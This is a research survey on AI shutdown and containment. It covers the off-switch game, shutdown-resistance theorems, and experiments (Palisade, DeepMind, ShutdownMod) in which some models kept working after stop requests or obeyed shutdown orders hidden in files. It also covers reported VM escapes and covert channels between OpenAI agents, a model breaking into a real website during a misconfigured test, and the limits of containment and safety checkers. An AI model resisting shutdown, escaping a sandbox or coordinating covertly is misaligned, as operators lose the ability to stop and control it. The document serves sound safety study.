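Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from past stops. An agent that can plan might also resist a stop it has never experienced, because it can work out that shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot "can't fetch the coffee" if it is dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when such an agent would have a reason to leave its switch alone. In its model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure whether a planned action would help. The action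 is worth *U* to the human, and shutdown is worth 0.

The robot has three options. It can bypass the human and act, which is worth the average of *U* (E[*U*]). It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer to the human by proposing the action and leaving the switch working. A faultless human would allow the action when *U* is positive and press the switch when it is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Deferring is never worse than either alternative, and it is better if the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative.

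Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Deferring to a faultless human is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the human prevents the bad outcome.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 9(1 − *e*) − 2*e* = 9 − 11*e*. This exceeds 7, the value of bypassing the switch, only when *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If the human is wrong a quarter of the time, then by the robot's own estimate, bypassing the switch serves the human better than deferring.

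The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the less human error it takes to make deference a bad choice:

| Probability that the action is harmful | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deference pays while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 7 − 13*e* | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 0.02 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | Never |

A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which gives a robot more reason to defer to them. They accept that a robot should sometimes ignore the person at the switch, for example when that person is a toddler being taken to preschool by a self-driving car.

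Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything, because it then couldn't choose useful actions. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. If it could learn about *U* in another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

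The off-switch game shows that leaving the switch alone can be rational for a machine whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences and that is uncertain what those preferences are. It does not show how to train such a machine.

### Theorems that predict resistance

Thorstad examines two other mathematical results that reach more worrying conclusions from different assumptions. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley considered an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley proved that if the agent cares about the results of its actions but not about whether it has tampered with the button, it will prevent the press whenever it prefers the outcome of continuing to run.

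Thorstad replies that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. A dog that would like to eat something disgusting may still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent might take an urgent request as evidence that continuing would be harmful, or just care about respecting the request. Thornley's theorem does not rule this out, because the agent it describes has received no request.

The other theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár in 2023, concerns situations an agent did not meet in training. It assumes that all goals consistent with the agent's training are equally likely. In some new situations, far more of those goals favour continuing than shutting down. Thorstad objects that trained models generalise better than this. In his example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. That is a strong objection to treating every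 goal as equally likely, but it doesn't show that models generalise correctly from ordinary work to shutdown requests, which may be rare in their training.

One proposed remedy is to train agents to be indifferent to how long they run. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in grid worlds that chose almost at random between shorter and longer runs, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up useful work, since it chooses the shorter run about half the time even when a longer run would let it collect a second coin.

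### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) describes an AI system whose primary goal is to be switched off, an idea others had discussed before. This is the opposite of making the system indifferent to shutdown. Its secondary goal is to do useful work, which it pursues only if it cannot reach the switch.

Conitzer describes two sandboxes, one inside the other, with a simple off-switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak so that any system with dangerous abilities can get out and press the switch. A less capable system stays inside and does its work. Conitzer compares the arrangement to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

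An informal theorem sets out what would have to be true for this to work. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that satisfies four conditions:

- It is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system above this level, but below the dangerous one, before they try anything stronger.
- That system immediately leaves the inner sandbox and presses the switch.
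- People then stop building stronger systems.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever creates a system with the dangerous level of ability. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and presents the theorem as a way to show what could go wrong.

The first condition requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability. The second fails if abilities jump suddenly. The third fails if the system delays its shutdown, perhaps to change the world so that nobody can restart it, or if it chooses a destructive way to switch itself off. The fourth depends on companies showing restraint, but they might strengthen the inner sandbox each time a product switched itself off. People could also come to depend on a system that stayed inside the sandbox for years and then suddenly found the switch.

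Conitzer also warns that a system may not pursue its stated goals straightforwardly. For example, a model trained to complete every task could finish its secondary work before shutting down. Researchers have found a similar conflict between finishing a task and stopping in experiments on language models.

### The 2025 experiments and Google DeepMind's reply

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this conflict by giving models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic a series of basic maths problems. After the third problem, the models received a warning that asking for the next one would shut down the computer. In one version of the test, the researchers also instructed the models to allow the shutdown. Clark (2025), summarising the first results in *Import AI 414*, reports that some OpenAI models avoided shutdown even then.

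Thorstad describes the fuller study, by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade, which covered 13 models. A model counted as resisting if it answered more questions after it should have been shut down. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. With the instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but fell to 2% when it was told that the instruction took priority over all others.

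According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), models were also consistently more likely to resist when Palisade moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, a standing instruction that normally takes priority over what the user types. In a small repeat of the experiment published by BlueDot Impact, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with the instruction in the system prompt. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 23%.

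Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models were responding to unclear instructions, because the same user had told them both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the researchers' tests in a similar environment, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each condition.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
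|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after shutdown | 100% |

These figures are based on a stricter standard than Palisade's. Anything except immediate compliance counted as a failure, including harmless steps such as submitting answers early. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of runs.

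OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each under the clearer instructions. When the researchers asked for the shutdown after the maths task, all three models complied every time. This result is the best evidence against a general drive to survive, because such a drive should not disappear when the task ends.

The replacement test is harder to interpret because Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be a trick or part of the puzzle, and a model that recognises a test may not treat the threat as real. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million sessions.

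In the comments under the post, one reader argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly what theorists had predicted, and that clearer instructions merely outweighed it in one case. Someone replying agreed that models may reason this way about a particular task, but denied that the experiment was evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the results. But an agent that keeps working after a stop request is a problem for its operator, whatever the reason. People who write instructions in a hurry will also not always make the priorities clear.

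### Tests on newer models

Two 2026 studies used more realistic tasks. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven kinds of office and computing work. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and in most versions the rules forbade the shortcut. Some shortcuts involved interfering with shutdown or maintenance controls, while others involved taking money or computing time without permission.

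The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. Making the official procedure impossible raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This fits the account of reward hacking, in which a restriction matters most when it keeps the agent from succeeding. However, the experiment did not test whether training caused the behaviour.

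In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) focused on requests to stop. They inserted a shutdown request at ten points in each of 150 recorded programming and computing sessions. They used six kinds of request, including a direct order, a cancelled task and a warning that the budget was nearly spent. With seven models, this gave 63,000 tests. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorised operator.

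The overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers. A model counts as non-compliant if it refuses, postpones the shutdown or keeps working. These rates slightly overstate resistance, because some models agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

The researchers also ran the tests without any way to check the request. In another test, they hid shutdown requests in files and other data that the models read while working. A model should ignore those requests, because otherwise anyone who could edit a file could stop it. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

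| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Wrongly obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

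Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the requests it could not check, but none of the ones it could check, so much of what looks like resistance may be reasonable suspicion. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, obeyed most of the genuine requests but also most of the fake ones.

A signature check does not remove the conflict with the task. In the sessions from real developers, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The most common reason models gave in these sessions, in about a quarter of cases, was that the task came first. Biyani and colleagues caution that such explanations are evidence about motives but do not establish what caused the behaviour. The budget warning sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect, as when Kimi K3 responded to one by hurrying to finish.

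These rates are far below Palisade's highest figures, but the tests differ too much to show that models have improved. The tasks in the 2026 study of shutdown requests were more ordinary, and models had a clear way to comply. On the two sets of benchmark tasks, the study also recorded the commands each model proposed without running them.

Some resistance to shutdown may be unrelated to a model's own task. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human loyalty from their training data, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If this behaviour occurs outside experiments, an operator could not assume that one agent would help stop another.

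A system can prepare for a shutdown without resisting it. Orseau and Armstrong noted that if people plan to stop a robot every night at 2am, it should get its work into a state where the stop does little damage. OpenAI disclosed a similar case in October 2026, described in IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026). An internal model working as a research assistant read that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered arranging its own restart, but instead saved notes for a handover, warned the researcher and asked for a missing credential, which it then used to move its work to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this was not misalignment, but that a model's preparations for shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

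All the experiments on stop requests measure whether a model cooperates, but an operator does not always need its cooperation. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output becomes an action only when a separate program carries it out. If that program stops accepting the model's output, the agent can do nothing more through it, however the model responds to the request. This works only while the program and the machine it runs on stay out of the agent's control.

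## How a virtual machine confines a program and where it falls short

A virtual machine can keep an agent away from the programs and computers that control it, even if the agent ignores instructions to stop. This protection depends on the hypervisor and on every connection people leave open between the virtual machine and the outside.

### How a hypervisor simulates a computer

A program in a virtual machine runs under its own operating system, which works as if it had a whole computer to itself. Software called a hypervisor supplies the virtual parts of that computer and controls their access to the real hardware.

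Most instructions, such as adding two numbers, run directly on the real processor, so a virtual machine is nearly as fast as an ordinary computer. If the operating system inside it attempts something that would affect the real machine, such as changing the processor's settings, the processor pauses it and hands control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor either imitates the expected result or refuses the request.

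Suppose a virtual machine receives 8 of a server's 256 gigabytes of memory. The hypervisor keeps a table that translates each address in those 8 gigabytes into a location in the server's physical memory, and the processor applies the table whenever a program in the virtual machine reads or writes memory. The other 248 gigabytes are not in the table, so the program has no address for them.

The virtual disk is usually a file on real storage, and the program cannot reach anything outside that file. A simulated network card passes outgoing data to software on the host, the physical computer running the virtual machine. That software can discard any data not addressed to a permitted destination.

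### What containers, virtual machines and air gaps still share

A container is a lighter way to isolate a program. It gives the program its own view of files and other running programs, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in small virtual machines, points out that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor.

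An air-gapped computer has no network connection to the outside, which blocks the easiest way out for an AI system. But *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) warns that an air gap does not protect the tests, monitoring systems or hardware inside it. If an AI system could falsify its own safety tests, people might later connect it to the internet.

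| | What the program has to itself | What it still shares with the outside |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Its own view of files and running programs | The host's kernel and hardware, and usually a network |
| Virtual machine | A kernel and simulated hardware | The hypervisor, the real hardware, and usually a network |
| Air-gapped computer | A whole physical machine | The people who use it, and whatever they carry in and out |

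Stronger isolation usually takes longer to start. According to *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), a full virtual machine often needs tens of seconds to start, which interrupts an agent that works in short steps. The small virtual machines in *Tracekit Box* start in a few tenths of a second. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) restricts a program without giving it a separate kernel and adds only about 5 milliseconds. An agent that runs 100 commands, each in a fresh environment, would wait more than half an hour in total at 20 seconds per start, 20 seconds at 0.2 seconds per start, and half a second with *Sandlock*.

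*SideKernel* (2026) says that, anecdotally, most users of AI coding agents do not run them in a sandbox. Without one, an agent on a user's computer can typically read and change whatever the user can.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied the limits of isolation long before cloud computing. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without the data leaking to the program's owner. For example, a company might want to use another firm's payroll software without revealing its salaries. The company can detect wrongly calculated wages by checking the figures, but a leak will generally leave no sign.

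Lampson began with a rule he called total isolation: a confined program "shall make no calls on any other program". The program must also keep no data from one use to the next, or it could store the salaries and hand them over when its owner next ran it. These restrictions would prevent leaks, but a program calls on the operating system even to open a file, and Lampson called total isolation "quite impractical".

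A more practical rule, which Lampson called transitivity, lets the confined program call other programs as long as each is either trusted or also confined. Suppose the payroll software cannot send messages but can use a printing service that can. The salaries could then leak through the printing service. Confining that service is not enough if it uses an unconfined storage service, so the rule has to cover every service in the chain.

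The chain of confined programs has to end at something the customer trusts. In 1973 this was the supervisor, the part of the operating system that ran all the other programs and so could not itself be confined. In a modern cloud, the trusted part includes the hypervisor and the host's kernel.

Even a trusted supervisor can let information out by accident. Lampson called paths "not intended for information transfer at all" "covert channels"; one example is a program's effect on how busy the computer is. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. But he argued that a supervisor could block the known ones by controlling the effects outsiders can observe, which might mean slowing the program down.

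Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that closing the covert channels seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance, while the other channels could be closed with little loss. Hiding timing differences completely would require giving each program a clock that depended only on its own activity, and its users would still have a sense of time from outside the system.

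Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. At one bit per second, a 400-gigabyte file of model weights would take about 100,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit secret key would take just over four minutes. Limiting the rate therefore protects weights much better than credentials, which are safer outside the virtual machine. *Tracekit Box* keeps credentials outside by giving the agent a placeholder, which software on the host replaces with the real credential only in requests to approved destinations.

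### Flaws in the isolating software

An operating system kernel can have tens of millions of lines of code, and one mistake may let a program inside a virtual machine affect the host, which security researchers call a virtual machine escape. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws for the main virtualisation and sandboxing products. For every major product they checked, critical flaws had been discovered in the previous two years, and the rate at which researchers were still finding them suggested that many more remained.

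Serious flaws were still coming to light in 2026. In July, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that a newly discovered hypervisor flaw had been in the code since 2010. In October, The Hacker News reported a critical flaw in software that almost every large cloud uses to keep customers apart. In November, it reported that researchers had used another flaw to read 127 gigabytes of memory on a live cloud host from inside a virtual machine. Three cases in five months are too few to show whether hypervisor security is improving or worsening, but they do show that the problem Babcock and colleagues described persists.

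The October flaw came to light because Vercel, a cloud development company, had invited outsiders to attack its sandbox. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* describes the two-week challenge, which offered $1 million. The researcher Paulos Yibelo read some of the host's memory from inside one of Vercel's live virtual machines, and on his own test machines he took full control of the host. The flaw was in the host's software, so a better virtual machine would not have prevented it.

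Yibelo's main reasoning tool was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although people directed the investigation and checked the results. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) reports that OpenAI also set its own agents to attack its safeguards, and that they found virtual machine escapes too.

Babcock and colleagues thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws that humans were capable of finding, but saw no reason to expect any product to withstand a smarter-than-human system. AI models now help find flaws, which makes this concern more immediate but also helps defenders. Defenders benefit most if they search before attackers do and install fixes quickly. One flaw went unnoticed for 16 years, so there may be many more still to find.

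### Hardware shared with other programs

Cloud companies keep prices down by running many customers' virtual machines on the same servers. According to 2007 slides from Portland State University, this kind of sharing is the root of covert channels, and more efficient sharing increases the risk.

OpenAI asked agents in separate virtual machines to exchange artificial secrets without a network connection or a shared writable file. The agents found a way through the processor they shared, so an operator who monitors only files and network traffic could miss coordination between agents. Both agents were cooperating, so the test does not show that one could steal secrets from an agent that wasn't, and the channel did not give either agent a route to the internet.

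A customer can avoid sharing a server with strangers by renting a whole one, at a higher price. This doesn't separate the customer's own agents from one another, so an operator worried about coordination between them has to put them on different servers.

AI models also need hardware that is hard to isolate. Most run on graphics chips, and Babcock and colleagues note that the software controlling these chips is complicated and needs low-level access to the machine. They also expected advanced AI to need many connected computers, but existing isolation tools were designed for single machines.

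Most agent sandboxes avoid these difficulties because the model runs elsewhere and only its commands run in the virtual machine. The virtual machine confines what the agent does with its tools, but not the model itself. The weights and the servers that run them need separate security measures.

### Why a coding agent needs a way out

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to add a chart to its website. The agent needs a charting package, which is a bundle of ready-made code, and that package may need a dozen others. Somebody has to decide how the agent will get all these packages.

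| Access | What the agent can do | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Fetch any package and read the instructions | The agent can send anything to almost any address |
| A package service only | Fetch most packages | The service has its own connection to the internet |
| Packages copied in beforehand | Use what somebody expected it to need | The packages themselves may contain harmful code |
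| No packages | Write all the code from scratch | Only the finished work leaves |

The setup in each row is safer than the one above but lets the agent do less. With packages copied in beforehand, the agent has to stop if it needs one that nobody foresaw. With no packages, a task that should take minutes could take much longer and produce worse code.

Many companies choose a package service as a compromise. Under Lampson's rule, the service must be trusted or confined, because the agent can call it and it can reach the internet. BTW Media likewise argues that a modern sandbox without direct internet access is not necessarily isolated. Axios reported that in 2026, OpenAI's models reached the internet through a flaw in a shared package service.

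After further tests, OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access until better safeguards justify restoring it. The Hacker News reports that training resumed on those terms on 1 October 2026. This closes an important route out, but the models can't practise on live websites during training.

People can also leave a connection open by mistake. OpenAI describes a cybersecurity test in which an outside company, Irregular, told the models that they had no internet access, but had set up the test environment incorrectly, so they did. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one, mistaking it for part of the exercise. The model didn't exploit a flaw in a hypervisor, so a perfect hypervisor would not have prevented the break-in.

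### The people who read the output

A system with no technical way out still has some influence on the people who read its output. Dobrev (2018), in *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project*, considers keeping an AI system in a virtual world, with no information about the real one. Dobrev thinks this would work, because the system could not aim at a world it did not know existed. But people would want weather forecasts or help with the housework, which would require giving it information about the real world. Dobrev also expects somebody would eventually give in to the temptation to let it out.

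The best-known test of that temptation is the AI-box experiment, which Eliezer Yudkowsky devised in 2002. One person plays a confined AI and another plays a gatekeeper who can release it. They talk by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky, playing the AI, reported persuading three of five gatekeepers to release it, but he kept the conversations secret.

Five games between volunteers are weak evidence of how often a trained employee would give in, and outsiders can't check what persuaded the three gatekeepers who did. The players also knew that no real AI would escape. Still, the games are evidence against the assumption that a gatekeeper who expects to refuse will always refuse, especially since the "AI" was only a human.

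Babcock and colleagues see reasons for both optimism and concern about gatekeepers, the people who deal with a confined system directly. Only a few are needed, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. But they could face very clever manipulation, and an employee might deliberately release the system for ideological reasons. Someone might also help it escape without realising, because the action that lets it out could look harmless.

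This last possibility is the most relevant to ordinary work, where nobody asks the gatekeeper to release an AI. A developer reads an agent's code, approves it and runs it on the company's real computers. The code has then left the virtual machine with permission, and only the developer's review can stop a hidden fault from reaching customers. If the agent writes 5,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer can check 200 an hour, reviewing one day's code takes 25 hours. The company then has to slow the agent down, hire more reviewers or accept code that nobody has read properly.

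A laboratory could limit the system's influence by restricting its output, for example to ten yes-or-no answers. Ten such answers can convey only 1,024 different messages, which leaves little room for persuasion and none for a working computer program.

### Where virtual machines hold

Cloud companies routinely use virtual machines to run programs from customers who have no reason to trust one another, and most of those programs never escape the virtual machine. SC Media reports that when an attacker takes over a virtual machine, the damage usually stops there. Vercel's challenge supports this. Yibelo could read some of the host's memory, but Vercel said no report showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data. The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, and developers have released a fix.

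That record is less reassuring for an agent that tries to escape, because most ordinary programs never do. If one attempt in a million succeeded, a group of agents making 10,000 attempts a day would escape once every 100 days on average.

However, failed attempts can warn the operator. If monitoring catches one attempt in 100, those agents will set off about 100 alarms a day, or about 10,000 before the first success. The operator would have plenty of time to stop them if somebody responds to the alarms. This calculation is too optimistic if the agents' attempts are mostly of a kind the monitoring cannot detect.

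Babcock and colleagues divide containment into three levels according to how much inconvenience developers would accept.

| Level | Standard | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Simple and convenient | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
| Medium | Modest extra cost | Independent supervision tested with drills, specialised hardware |
| Heavy | Strong theoretical reasons to believe nothing can get around it | A few yes-or-no answers, running the system only in encrypted form |

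They put virtual machines in the lightest category of containment and doubted that light measures would be enough for a superintelligent system. They also expected competition to rule out heavy containment, because any developer who adopted it would fall behind. Researchers have since proposed hypervisors specifically for dangerous AI models. One of these, Guillotine, would need custom hardware.

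Babcock and colleagues say containment is "not a long-term solution for AI safety". They propose using it to test systems while developers try to make the systems themselves safe, for example by training them to accept correction. They expect developers to get this wrong on the first try, and a virtual machine can keep the effects of many such mistakes inside the laboratory. A virtual machine offers less protection once the system is in use, because customers will want to connect the system to their files, their accounts and the internet.

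## Whether a program can check that an AI system is safe to run

An operator would benefit from knowing whether an AI system will do harm before connecting it to the outside world. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no program can determine this for every possible system, and concludes that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The proof about programs is sound, but it rules out much less than the title suggests.

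### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. Running a program can show that it halts, but one that has run for a year might still finish tomorrow. For example, a program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. Predicting whether it halts means settling Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes the conjecture as still open.

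In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will halt on that input. If such a predictor existed, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, then loops forever if the prediction is "halts" and stops if it is "runs forever", so the prediction would be wrong either way. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares this program to an author who looks up a library catalogue's prediction of whether they will write a sequel, then does the opposite.

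### The proof in steps

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect safety checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can examine any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any computation *T* with any input *I*. It runs in isolation, so it harms nobody by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and, if that ever finishes, does something harmful.
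4. HaltHarm harms people if *T* halts, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
5. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether *T* halts.
6. This would work for every *T* and *I*, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, the researchers assume that it could run any computation and take at least one harmful action. They define containment as a strategy that stops the system from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need a checker that is impossible to build.

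The journal version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) is more cautious. It describes only "total containment" as impossible and accepts that an approximate checker could work with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". This is a large concession because engineers rarely expect a safeguard to be perfect.

### Proofs about particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge objected that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict.

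Alfonseca and colleagues used a puzzle called the busy beaver to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. It asks how long a very simple theoretical computer with a given number of internal states can run before halting. In 2021, about 40 five-state machines still had no proof of whether they halt. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, have since settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof covering 181,385,789 machines. They wrote programs that each handled a large family of machines, then proved the last 13 cases individually, because they had no universal method. One of these 13 machines behaves chaotically for more than 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it settles into an endless loop.

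This supports CSER's point, since people settled these particular cases despite the general theorem. It also shows how much work particular cases can take. Some six-state machines already look mathematically hard, and a machine with only 25 states can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. An AI system is vastly more complicated than any of these machines.

CSER adds that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, in which case the assumption Alfonseca and colleagues rely on would not hold. But many current agents are used mainly to write and run code. For those agents the assumption is fairly realistic, unless the operator restricts what the code can do or how long it can run.

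### Time limits and cautious checkers

A time limit makes the question answerable. To learn whether a program will do something forbidden within an hour, an operator can run it in isolation for an hour and watch. Real computers also have finite memory, so in theory a checker could examine every state they can reach. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

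Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster, in the worst case, than running the program for the whole permitted time. The proof uses Turing's trick again, with a program that consults the checker and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs written this way, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran each program to the limit was always right, and the seven faster ones were wrong every time.

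Programs that nobody designed to defeat a checker are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6% eventually performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, with 24 instructions, watching for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and watching for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Watching for 128 steps missed none at any program length. Random programs are a poor guide to code written by an AI agent, but the contrast shows why a low average error rate may not be enough. A system trying to get past the checker can look for the rare program on which the checker fails.

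A checker can avoid approving anything harmful by rejecting whatever it cannot prove safe. Linux does this with certain small programs that extend its kernel, and it therefore also rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows that every such checker must do so, using the example of a program that does something forbidden if that checker approves it and otherwise does nothing. A reliable checker never approves this program, so the program never does anything forbidden and is safe.

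Checkers differ in how many safe programs they wrongly reject. In one set of very small models, Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule that rejects any model containing the forbidden action anywhere. It accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

A checker that blocks every harmful program but also some harmless ones would be enough for safety, but it does not count as containment under the definition that Alfonseca and colleagues use. Their remaining objection is the practical one that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They argue that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not work under such restrictions. That may be true, but it is a judgement about usefulness that the theorem does not prove.

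### Guarantees that need no prediction

The proof also requires that the program can cause harm. On a computer with no outside connections, HaltHarm's harmful step has no effect, so nobody needs to predict the result before running it. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that complete isolation is possible, but say it would mean losing most of the system's benefits.

An operator can also allow a short list of actions and prove that the software carrying them out stays within set limits. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, did this for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They proved that the framework reads only files in the agent's workspace, calls only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. The proof makes no assumptions about the AI model, so it holds whichever actions on the list the model requests, in any order. AI models wrote the specification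 and the proof, and software checked each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the framework. Flaws in the operating system or hardware, like those that allow programs to escape virtual machines, could let the agent bypass it. The proof also doesn't establish whether the agent's messages are truthful. If the list includes a general command that can run any other program, the guarantee is almost useless.

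In their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo and colleagues propose checking a model's outputs one at a time. A "judge" program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This works because a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, so it always finishes. But an agent runs the model in a loop, which may never end, and a series of individually acceptable outputs may add up to something harmful. The preprint recommends a fixed limit on the number of steps, so that the whole run must also finish.

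### What continued learning adds

If a system keeps learning after the check, its later behaviour depends on data that did not exist at the time. Test reports and safety reviews refer to one set of weights, as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out, so changing the weights can invalidate them.

Most current language models avoid this problem because their weights stay fixed during use. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that if models start updating their weights during use, a previously safe model could become unsafe. A malicious user might feed it harmful data, or it might lose some of its safety training while learning something else. Even with fixed weights, an agent can behave differently because of notes it has saved. A proof that covers every possible input would cover those notes, but tests cover only the situations the testers tried.

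Repeating the full check after every update is often impractical. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead look for a region around the current weights in which every possible model keeps a stated property. Their method moves any update that would leave the region back to its edge, so the property is guaranteed to hold whatever the new data contain. Suppose a model has a single weight of 0.50 and the property provably holds from 0.45 to 0.58. If training proposes 0.61, the method sets the weight to 0.58.

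The researchers tested the method on small benchmarks for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and classifying hate speech. The property in these tests was usually accuracy on an earlier task, which is much easier to measure than safety. The method also limits what the model can learn, because a new skill may require weights outside the region.

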